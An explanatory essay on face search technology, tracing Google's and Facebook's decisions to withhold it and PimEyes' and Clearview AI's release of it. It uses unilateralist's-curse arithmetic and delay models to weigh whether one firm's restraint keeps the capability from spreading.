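# Face recognition with many developers: whether one firm's restraint can keep a dangerous capability from spreading

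## What face search is, and who built it first

Face search software takes a photograph of an unknown person and finds other images of the same face, which usually leads to a name. The CIA paid for an attempt in the early 1960s that did not work very well, the journalist Kashmir Hill said in a talk at the University of Virginia's law school. Police began searching collections of mug shots in the early 2000s, with mostly disappointing results, Hill writes in *'I'd never seen such an audacious attack on anonymity before'*, an extract from her book *Your Face Belongs to Us* (2023). Then computers became faster, machine learning improved, and people put billions of photographs of themselves and each other online, so software could search the public internet by face.

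Google had a working system of this kind by 2011 and Facebook had one by 2017, but neither company let the public use it. Two much smaller companies, PimEyes and Clearview AI, then sold the kind of tool the large ones had withheld. This history is a convenient test of what one developer achieves by declining to release a dangerous tool that others can also build.

### How a search works

In OIPC BC's *Order P21-08*, the privacy commissioner of British Columbia divides Clearview's tool into four stages. First, the company scrapes images from public websites, using a program to copy them in bulk. It then converts each face into a numerical representation. When a user uploads a photograph, the software compares it with the stored representations. Finally, the software returns a list of matching images.

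Face search software must first find any faces in a picture. This step, called detection, doesn't identify anyone. SceneTap, a start-up, used detection to help customers see what the crowd was like at more than 50 Chicago bars. Leibowitz (2011) gave this example in *Opening Remarks of FTC Chairman Jon Leibowitz As Prepared For Delivery*, at a workshop of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency.

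Next, a neural network, a program trained on many example photographs, turns the detected face into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that some writers call a faceprint. *Steal Your Face*, a short 2020 explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the numbers as measurements such as the distance between the eyebrows or the angle of the cheekbones. This is a useful picture, though in modern networks few of the numbers correspond to anything a person could point to. Training pushes two photographs of the same person towards similar lists and photographs of different people towards dissimilar ones.

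The developer runs the same network in advance over every face in its gallery, the stored collection of faces with the web addresses they came from. A search compares one new list of numbers with a very large number of stored ones and gives each pair a similarity score. The software returns the images that score above a threshold set by the developer, with links. The most confident matches come first and the lookalikes last, as Hill explained in the UVA Law talk.

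PimEyes displays links rather than names, but a link is often enough to identify someone. Its chief executive, Giorgi Gobronidze, told Allyn (2023), in *'Too dangerous'*, that the company identifies websites, not people. Allyn replies that a user needs very little detective work to get from the website to the person. If the link leads to a LinkedIn profile or a page of staff biographies, the user can read the name there.

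### Why searching is harder than unlocking a phone

Many people already use face recognition every day to open a phone or pass a border gate. These systems make a one-to-one comparison. In *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*, a 2023 Fresh Air radio interview, Hill describes arriving at Heathrow Airport, where the gate compared her face with the faceprint on her passport's chip. Face search is one-to-many identification. It compares one face with many others, and each additional comparison adds a chance of a false match.

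Suppose the threshold is such that two photographs of different people pass as a match once in a million comparisons. This is the false-match rate. For a phone, one in a million is excellent, since a stranger who picks it up has one chance in a million of getting in. For a search, the expected number of false candidates is the size of the gallery multiplied by the false-match rate:

1,000,000,000 faces × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 false candidates.

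The right person may be among the thousand, or may not be in the gallery at all, in which case every candidate is wrong. To bring the expected number of false candidates down to about one, the developer needs a false-match rate of one in a billion. Even at that rate, if the comparisons are independent, a search still has a 63% chance of returning at least one wrong face. The developer can raise the threshold to cut false matches, but this also rejects more true ones, particularly when the photograph is blurred or taken from an odd angle.

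Clearview's gallery held about 3 billion images when Hill first heard of the company in 2019, and 40 billion by the time of the UVA Law talk. At one false match in a billion, searching 40 billion images would yield about 40 false candidates. Many of those could be photographs of a single lookalike, because one person can appear in many images. A search for Hill's own face brought up roughly 160 different photographs.

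Clearview advertised an accuracy rate of 98.6%, but that figure is hard to interpret without the size of the gallery and the match threshold. Police officers were using the app in real cases years before the company submitted its algorithm to NIST, the federal standards institute, for testing, according to Hill's interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Your Face Belongs to Us*. A man in Georgia spent about a week in jail because Clearview had wrongly matched his face to a surveillance image from a shop in Louisiana, a state he had never visited.

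Still, the technology now works well enough to use on ordinary people. Hill used PimEyes to search for colleagues who had consented. It found one from a photograph in which they wore a COVID mask, and another in the background of a crowd around a basketball star.

### The same search, for good and bad ends

Face search is dual-use, meaning the same tool can serve beneficial and harmful purposes with little or no change. One of the strongest cases in its favour comes from a child abuse investigation. A US Department of Homeland Security officer had an image of an abuser but didn't know who or where he was. A Clearview search found him in the background of a stranger's Instagram picture, standing behind a counter at a bodybuilding convention in Las Vegas. The officer called the company that ran the counter, which led to an arrest. Hill told this story to Fresh Air and also described Ukraine's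 use of Clearview to identify dead Russian soldiers and notify their families, which some observers found more disturbing than humane. A tool that identifies who is in the room would obviously help blind people, as Allyn notes, and anyone who forgets names.

The harmful uses need no extra engineering. A protester outside an abortion clinic could photograph a woman leaving it and learn who she is. A man rejected by a woman in a bar could find out where she lives. Governments could name everyone at a demonstration. Some misuse is documented. One heavy user of PimEyes told Hill that he had searched for the real names of women who performed in pornography under aliases, and had then run female Facebook friends through the site to look for naked photographs and found some.

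In each of these cases, the user submits a face and gets back a list of links, and the software can't distinguish an investigator from a stalker. A developer can restrict who gets an account or write rules, but rules are weak on their own. PimEyes tells its customers to search only for themselves or for people who consent, but nothing in the software stops them from searching for anyone else. Decisions about the good uses therefore depend largely on who has access, so it matters a great deal whether a developer releases the capability, meaning makes it usable by people outside the company.

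Most people in a city are anonymous to the strangers around them, and this affects how they behave. Face search can take that anonymity away even without any single misuse. The ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, argued in its comment on the FTC's guidance that the real issue was whether this everyday anonymity would survive.

### Google and Facebook hold back

In 2010, after an outcry over its social network Buzz, Google delayed a face recognition launch over fears of stalking and fraud, according to ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms*. In May 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told a conference that building a database of faces would cross "the creepy line" and that Google was unlikely to do it. He also predicted, "Some company, by the way, is going to cross that line," as quoted in Spak (2011), *Google: Facial Recognition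 Too Creepy for Us*.

Later that month, Schmidt told another conference, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it" (Simpson, 2011, *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*). As far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop. Some months later, he described the system to a Minnesota audience, and the Star Tribune reported the details. The system took a picture of a room and tried to identify everyone in it. It had a 50% chance of naming a person who faced the camera and had at least 13 photographs on the internet.

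That tool is modest by today's standards, and its roughly even chance of success may have made it easier to give up. Still, the decision is a very clear example of unilateral restraint, in which a developer withholds a technology with no assurance that others will do the same. Schmidt expected that they would not. Moe (2011), in *"Too creepy for Google" barrier somehow met*, drew the same conclusion within days, remarking that if the technology was coming, someone was going to use it.

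The restraint was also narrow. Google declined to offer one use of face recognition, the naming of strangers, but did not give up the technology. That July it bought a face recognition company, Pittsburgh Pattern Recognition, which led Simpson, a consumer advocate, to doubt that Schmidt's words meant anything. In December it introduced Find My Face, which suggested the names of friends in a user's photographs.

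Other developers appeared to share that limit. Hill remembers a federal workshop in Washington where companies, officials and privacy advocates disagreed about much but all agreed that nobody should release an app to identify strangers. The book extract does not name the event, but the best match is the FTC's "Face Facts" forum of 8 December 2011, where Google, Facebook, Intel and several start-ups took part alongside advocates and regulators.

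Written accounts of that day describe less agreement than Hill remembers. Bracy (2011), who covered the forum for an association of privacy professionals, describes companies promising privacy protections and consumer choice but mentions no joint pledge. On Twitter, the FTC (2011) noted one point of consensus, that consumers should receive notice when someone uses the technology on them. The closest thing to a written rule was nonbinding guidance the next year. In announcing its staff report *Facing Facts*, the FTC advised companies to get a person's consent before identifying that person to someone who could not otherwise identify them.

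It seems most accurate, then, to call this a taboo, meaning a common understanding among developers that a product should not be released, with no contract or penalty to enforce it. Hill's account is good evidence that people in the industry felt such a taboo, but weaker evidence that they had agreed to anything.

The taboo held at Facebook for some years. In 2017 its engineers fixed a smartphone to the brim of a baseball cap with rubber bands. When the wearer turned towards someone in the room, the phone spoke that person's name. Hill watched a video of the demonstration and described it to Sullivan in *‘Why weren’t we prepared for a superpower like this being unleashed?’*. According to Hill, Facebook did not want to be the first to release such a tool, and worried that it might be illegal as well as unethical. These motives differ, because a company that only wants to avoid being first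 may well release its own tool after another company does.

### PimEyes and Clearview AI release it

In 2017, two programmers in Poland founded PimEyes, a website where anyone can upload a face and see matching pictures for free. A subscription of about $30 a month adds links to where the pictures appear and allows 25 searches a day. When Hill demonstrated the site at Harvard in 2023, its gallery held 2.8 billion faces, according to the Harvard Gazette's *How facial-recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023). Allyn puts the staff at about 12. In its early days the site struck Hill as a scam that did not work very well and drew heavily on pornographic sites, but it later improved. Its gallery is still smaller than Clearview's, and Hill told Fresh Air that it leaves out social media.

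Clearview AI came out of American politics. Its technical founder, Hoan Ton-That, was an Australian programmer who had made Facebook quizzes and an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people in photographs. At the 2016 Republican convention, Ton-That and a friend, the conservative provocateur Charles Johnson, wished for a tool to identify allies among the strangers around them. There they met the investor Peter Thiel, who later became their first backer. The product was called Smart Checker at first. The founders used it early on to screen ticket buyers for the DeploraBall, a party in Washington for Trump's inauguration, and turned away at least two anti-fascist activists. They later cited this success in a pitch to the Hungarian government. The Harvard Gazette dates the app's launch to 2017, though *Steal Your Face* puts the company's founding a year earlier.

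Clearview originally wanted to sell to anyone who would pay, rather than to police in particular, Hill told Hendrix. It approached hotels, property companies and several billionaires. The grocery owner John Catsimatidis tested the app as a way to identify ice cream thieves but did not install it in his shops. He kept it on his phone, and once had a waiter photograph his daughter's dinner date to find out who the man was. Other investors and celebrities also had the app.

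Clearview came to policing almost by accident. A security executive who was vetting the app for a property company had worked for the New York police, thought former colleagues would like it, and introduced them to Clearview. The company gave free trials to individual officers, who needed little more than an email address to get one, and they told officers elsewhere about the app. By the time Hill received a tip in the autumn of 2019, the company's lawyer, Paul Clement, had written in a legal memo that more than 200 law enforcement agencies were using the app, and almost nobody outside policing had heard of the company.

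Clearview tried to stay secret. It put an alert on Hill's face so that staff knew when an officer searched for the reporter, and they called officers to tell them to stop talking. For a time it also blocked results for her face. The New York Times published Hill's article, "The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It", in January 2020. In a later lawsuit settlement, Clearview agreed not to sell access to its gallery to private companies or individuals.

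Hill and the experts she consulted at first took Clearview for a technical advance. After further reporting, Hill called it an "ethical breakthrough, not a technological one", since Google and Facebook had already built face search. The photographs were online with little protection against scraping, and researchers had published much of the recognition software, so a small team could assemble the rest. Her conclusion is persuasive about who was first but less informative about quality. Google's 2011 prototype needed 13 photographs of a person for an even chance of recognizing them, and officers who used Clearview said it worked better than anything they had tried.

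### Levels of availability

"Released" covers several quite different situations. The table sorts them by who is able to run a search.

| Level | Who can search | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal prototype | The developer's own staff | Google's system of 2011; Facebook's baseball cap |
| Police only | Officers with an account | Clearview AI after its settlement |
| Paying public | Anyone with a subscription | PimEyes |
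| Wearable device | Anyone wearing the device, at a glance | Camera glasses linked to a face search service |
| Published code | Anyone able to run the software | Open-source recognition models, without a gallery |

A tool can move in either direction between these levels. Clearview started with businesses and rich individuals as well as police, then narrowed its customer base. The levels are not strictly in order of danger, because the danger depends as much on the gallery as on the device.

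In 2024, two Harvard students combined Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses with PimEyes and identified strangers on the Boston subway, as MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026) recounts. Any PimEyes subscriber could already run such a search, but the glasses made it faster and easier to conceal. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has considered its own face recognition feature, which reportedly would not let wearers look up just anyone. The feature was still inactive in June 2026, although *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reported that code for it was already in an app with millions of downloads. Such a feature could have far more users than PimEyes while identifying fewer strangers for each user.

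Publishing code is the step no developer can reverse, because copies remain after the original is gone. But code alone isn't enough for face search, because a recognition model only turns faces into embeddings, and someone still has to collect the faces to compare them with.

Wide availability here means that an ordinary member of the public can identify a stranger cheaply and quickly. PimEyes comes close. It falls short mainly in coverage, because a person whose only pictures are on social media may not turn up. So the capability that Google withheld in 2011 reached the public in partial form within about a decade.

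That outcome alone does not tell us what the restraint was worth. We can't observe what would have happened if Google had released its system in 2011, and nobody knows how many other developers could have built one in the meantime and chose not to. The question has two parts. The first is how much the chance of wide availability by a given date rises if more developers are able to build a face search tool. The second is the counterfactual effect of one developer's restraint, which is how much lower that chance is if the developer abstains than if it releases, with the number of capable developers held fixed. The date matters because a refusal that only delays wide availability by several years is worth something different from one that prevents it.

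## The case that one firm's restraint cannot hold

When Google shelved its face search tool in 2011, Eric Schmidt predicted that some other company would go ahead. If he was right, it is hard to see what purpose the refusal served. Any developer that can build such a tool can release it without anyone else's permission, so the public gets it as soon as the least cautious developer decides to release it, however many others refuse.

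Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this argument its standard form. They consider cases where any member of a group can act alone, the action affects everybody, and the members honestly disagree about whether it would do good. The action will then happen too often, because it happens whenever the most optimistic member thinks it worthwhile. They call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859. Australia then had virtually no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. Austin thought a few could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

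The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest estimate wins. If the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner overpays, and more bidders make this worse. Unlike a bidder who overpays and loses their own money, a developer who wrongly judges a face search tool harmless mostly harms other people.

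### The arithmetic

Suppose N developers can each release a face search tool. Let V* be the true value of releasing it, counting benefits and harms to everyone. If V* is negative, the world would be better off without the release. No developer knows V*, so each one forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error d, and releases the tool if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, and F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x.

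If the tool is in fact harmful, a developer releases it by mistake when the error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, meaning d is greater than −V*. The probability of that is

p = 1 − F(−V*).

The developer holds back with probability F(−V*). Since the errors are independent, all N hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, and the chance that at least one wrongly releases is

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

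Bostrom and colleagues work this through for V* = −1 and errors from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The harm is then about as large as a typical error in judging it. F(1) is 0.841, so a lone developer wrongly releases 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer wrongly releases is 29% with two developers, just under 50% with four, 58% with five, and 82% with ten. The risk rises even though each developer is as careful as the lone one, because there are more chances for somebody to make a large enough mistake.

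In an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas prove that P approaches 1 as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit smaller than the harm, so that nobody could make a large enough mistake. General caution lowers p, but P still rises with every developer added.

The result depends heavily on how obvious the harm is. If V* is −2 rather than −1, five developers produce a wrongful release 11% of the time and twenty produce one 37% of the time. At −3, even twenty produce one less than 3% of the time. So the curse is worst for tools whose harm is real but debatable. Face search seems to fit that description fairly well. Someone thinking of the abuser found through a convention photograph, and not of the woman leaving an abortion clinic, could sincerely conclude that the tool does more good than harm.

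### What one refusal removes

The same formula gives the value of a refusal, although there are two ways to measure it. The first is to take one developer out of the pool, for example because it has promised never to release. The chance of a wrongful release then falls by

p(1 − p)^(N−1).

This is about 13 percentage points with two developers, 8 with five, 3 with ten, and 0.6 with twenty. These figures are small partly because the developer would probably have judged the release harmful anyway, in which case the promise changes nothing.

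The second measure applies to a developer that was about to release and holds back. Its refusal lowers the probability of release from 1 to the chance that at least one of the other N − 1 developers releases, a reduction of (1 − p)^(N−1). This is the counterfactual effect of the decision itself, and it is a good deal larger than the first measure.

| Developers able to release | Chance that at least one wrongly releases | Points removed by taking one developer out of the pool | Points removed when a developer about to release holds back |
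|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16 | 100 |
| 2 | 29% | 13 | 84 |
| 4 | 50% | 9 | 60 |
| 5 | 58% | 8 | 50 |
| 10 | 82% | 3 | 21 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.6 | 4 |

The smaller figures are what an outsider should expect from a pledge before knowing how the developer would have judged the matter. The larger figures better fit a company that has a working tool and a real decision to make. On either measure, each extra developer cuts the value of a refusal by about 16%.

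On these numbers, one firm's restraint clearly achieves something when two or five firms could release the capability, but almost nothing when twenty could. The pessimistic case therefore holds only if there are many capable developers or if developers are much more willing to release than assumed in the model.

### Profit, rivalry and indifference

There are good reasons to expect the second. Bostrom and colleagues stress that the unilateralist's curse doesn't depend on self-interest. Every agent in their model wants only the common good, whereas companies also want money. In the working paper, they note that self-interested agents can go wrong because what benefits them may differ from what is good for everyone, and because they may overestimate how much they will benefit.

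Suppose each developer in the model adds a private gain of 0.5 to its estimate, half the size of the harm to the world. Each developer's chance of releasing, p, then rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of five developers makes a harmful release rises from 58% to 84%. With a private gain of 1, p is 50% and the chance for five developers is 97%. If one developer that was about to release then holds back, the chance of a harmful release falls by only 6 points, compared with 50 points when there is no private gain.

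*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of when to release AI systems, defines a laboratory's private payoff as its profit minus the share of the harm that it bears or cares about. For face search that share could be very small, because most of the harm falls on people whose faces are in the gallery, and they are not the customers. If the share is zero, the laboratory releases whenever release is profitable, and better information about the harm won't change its decision.

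One developer like that is enough. Its p is 1, so P is 1 whatever the others do. This seems to be the most powerful version of the pessimistic view, because it needs only one capable developer with no objection, not a large N or a mistake. Economists describe a similar problem in climate policy. Cooling the planet by geoengineering is cheap enough for one country to do alone, and the countries that suffer most from heat have the strongest reason to do it. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) credits Weitzman with the name "free-driver problem" for this situation, in which one actor can lower the temperature for everyone.

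Rivalry can also push p up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to build artificial general intelligence, finds conditions under which competitors deploy early even though the expected net value is negative. A higher risk of catastrophe doesn't deter them, and it widens the gap between when they deploy and when society would want them to. That result concerns disasters far larger than any face search could cause, so it is only suggestive here.

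Bostrom and colleagues describe a real case in which a belief about rivals led someone to abandon restraint. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, and realised a chain reaction might be possible. He assumed, correctly, that others were doing similar experiments, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

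### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Under this principle, someone acting for the common good should become less willing to take an action that any one of several people could take alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting. Their paper describes several ways to do this.

The most obvious remedy is for the parties to share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. This can be slow and costly, the parties may still disagree afterward, and they may not know who the others are. Face search had this last problem. The FTC's forum in December 2011 brought together many of the relevant companies, but neither PimEyes nor Clearview existed yet.

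A developer can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if nobody else releases, and in that case everyone else has probably judged the release harmful. So it should assume that its own estimate of the tool's value is the highest in the group, and lower it accordingly. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for acting when true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1.

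In the earlier example, where four developers face a tool with V* = −1, the chance of a wrongful release falls from 50% to 9% if all four adopt the threshold. If the tool were beneficial, with V* = 1, at least one of them would still release it 94% of the time, compared with nearly always before. But if only one developer adopts the threshold, the chance of a wrongful release falls only to about 42%.

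*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this reasoning further and argues that fully rational agents would never simply follow their own judgement. Suppose five people each get a signal about whether an action is good, and each signal is right 75% of the time. If everyone with a favourable signal acts, one person's choice affects the outcome only when the other four have unfavourable signals. In that case the chance that the action is good is under 4%, so the person should hold back. But if everyone always holds back, their inaction is no evidence about their signals, and each person should trust their own.

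Rational actors can reduce the risk by acting on a favourable signal only some of the time. In a group of fifteen, each should do so about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, the group would then take a harmful action in about 43% of cases, compared with 99% if everyone naively followed their signals. If the fifteen instead talked and decided by majority vote, they would get the answer wrong less than 2% of the time.

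The remaining remedy is to defer to a group or an institution about what to do, while keeping one's own opinion. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought." They note that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, though people are unlikely to adopt it. More realistic rules are to follow existing laws and customs, to hold a vote, or to imagine how a vote would go and act accordingly. Their best precedent is from 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the work.

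One problem with a vote is deciding who gets to take part. If Google, Facebook, PimEyes and Clearview had voted in 2017, they would presumably have tied two to two. Bostrom and colleagues observe that limiting the vote to those able to act leaves out anyone who never developed the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. It also leaves out the people affected, who for face search include almost everyone with a photograph online. But they also suggest that a party determined to go ahead whatever the result has a weak claim to a vote.

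Conformity has drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to colleagues with the same security clearance, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action does not deserve its bad reputation. The pessimist has a more basic objection. Bostrom and colleagues define a policy as lifting the curse if everyone in the situation follows it, but the developer most eager to release, whose compliance matters most, is the least inclined to comply.

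### Whether people correct for it

People might correct for the curse by instinct. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847. Some experiments gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges, while others had members of the public play games for money. They looked at cases where everyone who could trigger an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

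People often triggered the event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked the thought of being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes held back even when the event looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. But when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, the fear of blame reduced this excess.

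*Unilateralist*, Baldava's 2025 computer simulation, reconstructs the game in the fifth experiment. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens box A unless at least one member chooses B, which binds everyone. Each player gets a private signal pointing to one of the boxes, with a stated reliability between 51% and 100%, and decides in advance how reliable a signal for B must be for them to choose B.

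As a group grows, its members should demand much stronger evidence, but they demand only slightly more. In Baldava's fit to the experimental data, players in a group of three with a one-cent prize set their threshold at about 76% on average, very close to the best value of 75%. In a group of fifty they would set it at about 77%, although the best value is about 97%. Raising the prize to one dollar adds only about four points.

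If the prize is in box A and fifty players all use a threshold of 76%, at least one of them will wrongly choose B in about 95% of rounds. With a threshold of 97%, the figure falls to about 6%, and the group would still choose B in 98% of the rounds where B was correct. These are calculations from a simplified version of the game, not results that Lewis and colleagues reported, but they give a sense of how much more often a group errs when its members ignore its size.

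Auction experiments, which have a longer history, support the same conclusion. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, review evidence that the winner's curse survives high stakes, public information and moderate experience, and fades only among extremely experienced bidders. In one study, construction managers who bid for contracts in their jobs did no better in the laboratory than students. The researchers concluded that the curse is probably strongest when a market is just starting up. The first release of a new kind of tool comes at the very start of a market, and the developer has no chance to practice.

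The mistake behind these results is failing to ask what other people's choices reveal. Cohen and Li illustrate it with a game in which conditions are good three times in four. The first player knows whether conditions are good and enters only when they are. The second player doesn't know. If the second player enters, they gain 1 when the first player has also entered. When the first player has stayed out, they lose 1 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones. Since the first player stays out only when conditions are bad, entering is worth ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 5 = −½, and the second player should stay out. A second player who misses the connection treats the first player's absence as chance, unrelated to conditions, and expects an average loss of 2 when it happens. Entering then seems to be worth ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = +¼.

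A start-up that saw Google stay out of face search and took this only as a gap in the market would be making the same error. It is not known whether PimEyes or Clearview reasoned this way. A founder who understood why Google had stopped and wanted the business anyway did not make this error, so the model of well-meaning mistakes doesn't apply.

Overall, the experiments support the pessimist where many developers can release the technology, but less so where only a few can. Large companies with famous names and a frightening product look rather like the exception Lewis and colleagues found, which may partly explain why Google and Facebook held back.

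### Where face search departs from the model

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that existing institutions keep the curse under control in much of ordinary life. A chemist who forwards a doubtful drug candidate does little harm because later trials are designed to catch the problem. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Face search in the 2010s belonged to at least the last two, so it is reasonable to apply the model to it, though it doesn't fit all of the model's assumptions.

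The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the developers judge independently. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* lists as a condition for the curse that each actor decides on the basis of its own judgement. Face search does not meet this condition. Google had publicly explained its refusal, and several companies had discussed the technology at the FTC's forum. Even developers who never spoke to each other would have read the same research and newspapers, so they would tend to err in the same direction. In the extreme case where they all share a single error, the chance of a wrongful release stays at 16% however many developers there are.

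Developers also react to one another. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how to show that an advanced AI system is safe, considers the same formula for the risk that at least one of many AI subsystems causes a catastrophe, but rejects it partly because developers who see a failed attempt would tighten their controls before the next one. In face search, a scandal over one product could make the remaining developers more careful, and a commercial success could make them less careful.

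The developers were not equally capable either. Each counts as one in N, and Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of an action doesn't depend on who takes it. But Facebook had its users' photographs labeled with their names and PimEyes did not, so a release by Facebook would have been very different from one by PimEyes. Armstrong argues that a popular product from a large company like Google or Facebook reaches many people at once and is then hard to regulate away, while regulators can more easily undo a small company's product afterwards. N also presumably grew between 2011 and 2017 as computing became cheaper and researchers published better methods, but nobody knows what it was in either year.

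Finally, the model treats release as a single, all-or-nothing event. Commey's model gives an AI laboratory four options, ranging from access that the developer controls to files that anyone can download with few restrictions. Face search has had at least as many, from Clearview's police accounts to PimEyes's public website, and it isn't obvious which should count as the release that a refusal was supposed to prevent. The formula also has no dates, so P would be the same if PimEyes had appeared in 2012 instead of 2017.

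## The case that one firm's restraint still matters

Under the formula behind the pessimistic case, Google's refusal to release face search has no value if another developer was always going to release it eventually, whether the public waited one year or twenty. The arguments for restraint start from three things the formula omits: how long a refusal delays release, how developers differ, and how they influence one another.

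### Delay

Suppose each of N developers releases the tool at a constant rate of r per year, independently of the others. A rate of 0.1 means roughly a 10% chance in any given year. The rates add up, so the expected wait for the first release is

1/(Nr) years.

If one developer abstains, the wait becomes 1/((N − 1)r). With r = 0.1, the wait grows from five years to ten if one of two developers abstains, but by only about 40 days if one of ten does.

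These figures assume that all the developers are equally eager. If the abstaining firm would instead have released at a rate of 0.5 a year, and nine others release at 0.05 each, its abstention delays the first release by about 1.2 years on average. The firm would have had a 53% chance of being first (0.5/0.95), and in those cases the public waits another 2.2 years on average for another firm to release. These rates are illustrative, since nobody knows how likely any company was to release face search in a given year.

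| Developers | Expected wait if nobody abstains | Expected wait if one abstains | Chance of release within five years, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, at 0.1 each | 5 years | 10 years | 63%, 39% |
| Ten, at 0.1 each | 1 year | 1 year and 40 days | 99%, 99% |
| One at 0.5 (the abstainer), nine at 0.05 | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 99%, 89% |

A developer with a finished product has more influence than this, because holding back delays the capability by the whole wait for the next release. With nine other developers at 0.1 a year each, that wait averages about 13 months, compared with the earlier 40 days. Google was arguably in this position in 2011, and PimEyes appeared about six years later. But that single gap is very weak evidence about the underlying rate, because under the constant-rate model it is compatible with an average wait of anywhere from 20 months to more than two centuries.

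The extra time mainly helps people outside the company. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told Allyn that Washington should regulate face search, or even ban it, before it becomes too widespread. A ban is presumably easier to pass while few people rely on the product. Websites can also make photographs harder to copy in bulk, and people can take old pictures down. Even if nobody prepares, stalkers don't have the tool during the delay.

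The American record here is discouraging. Twelve years after Google's refusal, Allyn reported that the United States still had no federal law on face recognition, although Illinois penalised companies that scanned residents' faces without consent. Delay also does harm, because child abuse investigators have to wait too. The rates probably rise over time, because face search gets easier to build. If the nine less eager developers in the last example double their rates after the first year, the same abstention adds about seven months instead of fourteen.

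### Developers are not interchangeable

Facebook's labelled photographs included people who appeared nowhere else online, so its tool could have named people whom PimEyes would miss. A company like Meta, whose software already runs on millions of phones or glasses, could also switch on a feature through an update, while PimEyes depends on people finding its website. These differences are missing from the delay model, which treats any first release as equally bad.

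Suppose a platform's tool would have 100 million users and a small website's would have one million, and the same share of each tool's users would misuse it. If the website launches, the platform still prevents 99% of the misuse by not launching. Even if the platform's safeguards would cut misuse per user to a tenth of the website's, not launching prevents 91%.

The best reply is that misuse may not grow in proportion to the number of users. A determined stalker needs only one working tool and will probably find PimEyes. Small websites can also become famous quickly. Allyn describes TikTok videos, with many millions of views, that showed how to identify strangers with PimEyes and other search tools. One was about tracking down a cameraman at a Taylor Swift concert. The platform's restraint therefore seems to protect people mainly from curious neighbours or fellow passengers who would never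 pay for a subscription. That protection is a large part of everyday anonymity, but it does not prevent some of the worst cases.

### When decisions are linked

The curse formula also assumes that developers decide independently. Take ten developers who each have a 16% chance of releasing. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.84^10, or 83%. (The earlier table gave 82% because it used an unrounded figure.)

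Suppose the ten developers share a taboo that has a 50% chance of holding. If it holds, each has a 2% chance of releasing, and if it breaks, each has a 30% chance. The average developer is as likely to release as before, but the chance of at least one release is 18% if the taboo holds and 97% if it breaks, or 58% overall. These numbers are also illustrative.

A refusal helps mainly by strengthening the taboo. Every 10 points that a developer adds to the chance of the taboo holding cut the overall chance of a release by about 8 points. If one of the ten drops out without making the taboo more likely to hold, the chance of a release falls by only 1.4 points, compared with 3.3 points among independent developers. A famous company that explains its refusal in public, as Google did, is therefore more likely to have made a difference than an obscure one that quietly drops the project.

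A similar dispute concerns whether countries should race to build artificial general intelligence. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the reasoning of racing's supporters as a two-player game. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this account, partly because they think racing is far more dangerous than its supporters admit. They argue that racing may be warranted if the opponent is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and argue that a country can influence what its opponent does.

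With the payoffs above, restraint is the better choice for a firm only if the other player is more than 80% likely to copy its choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact payoffs, and a developer that cares about the public would value mutual restraint more highly. Still, weak influence on rivals would not be enough to justify restraint for a company that cares mostly about its own position.

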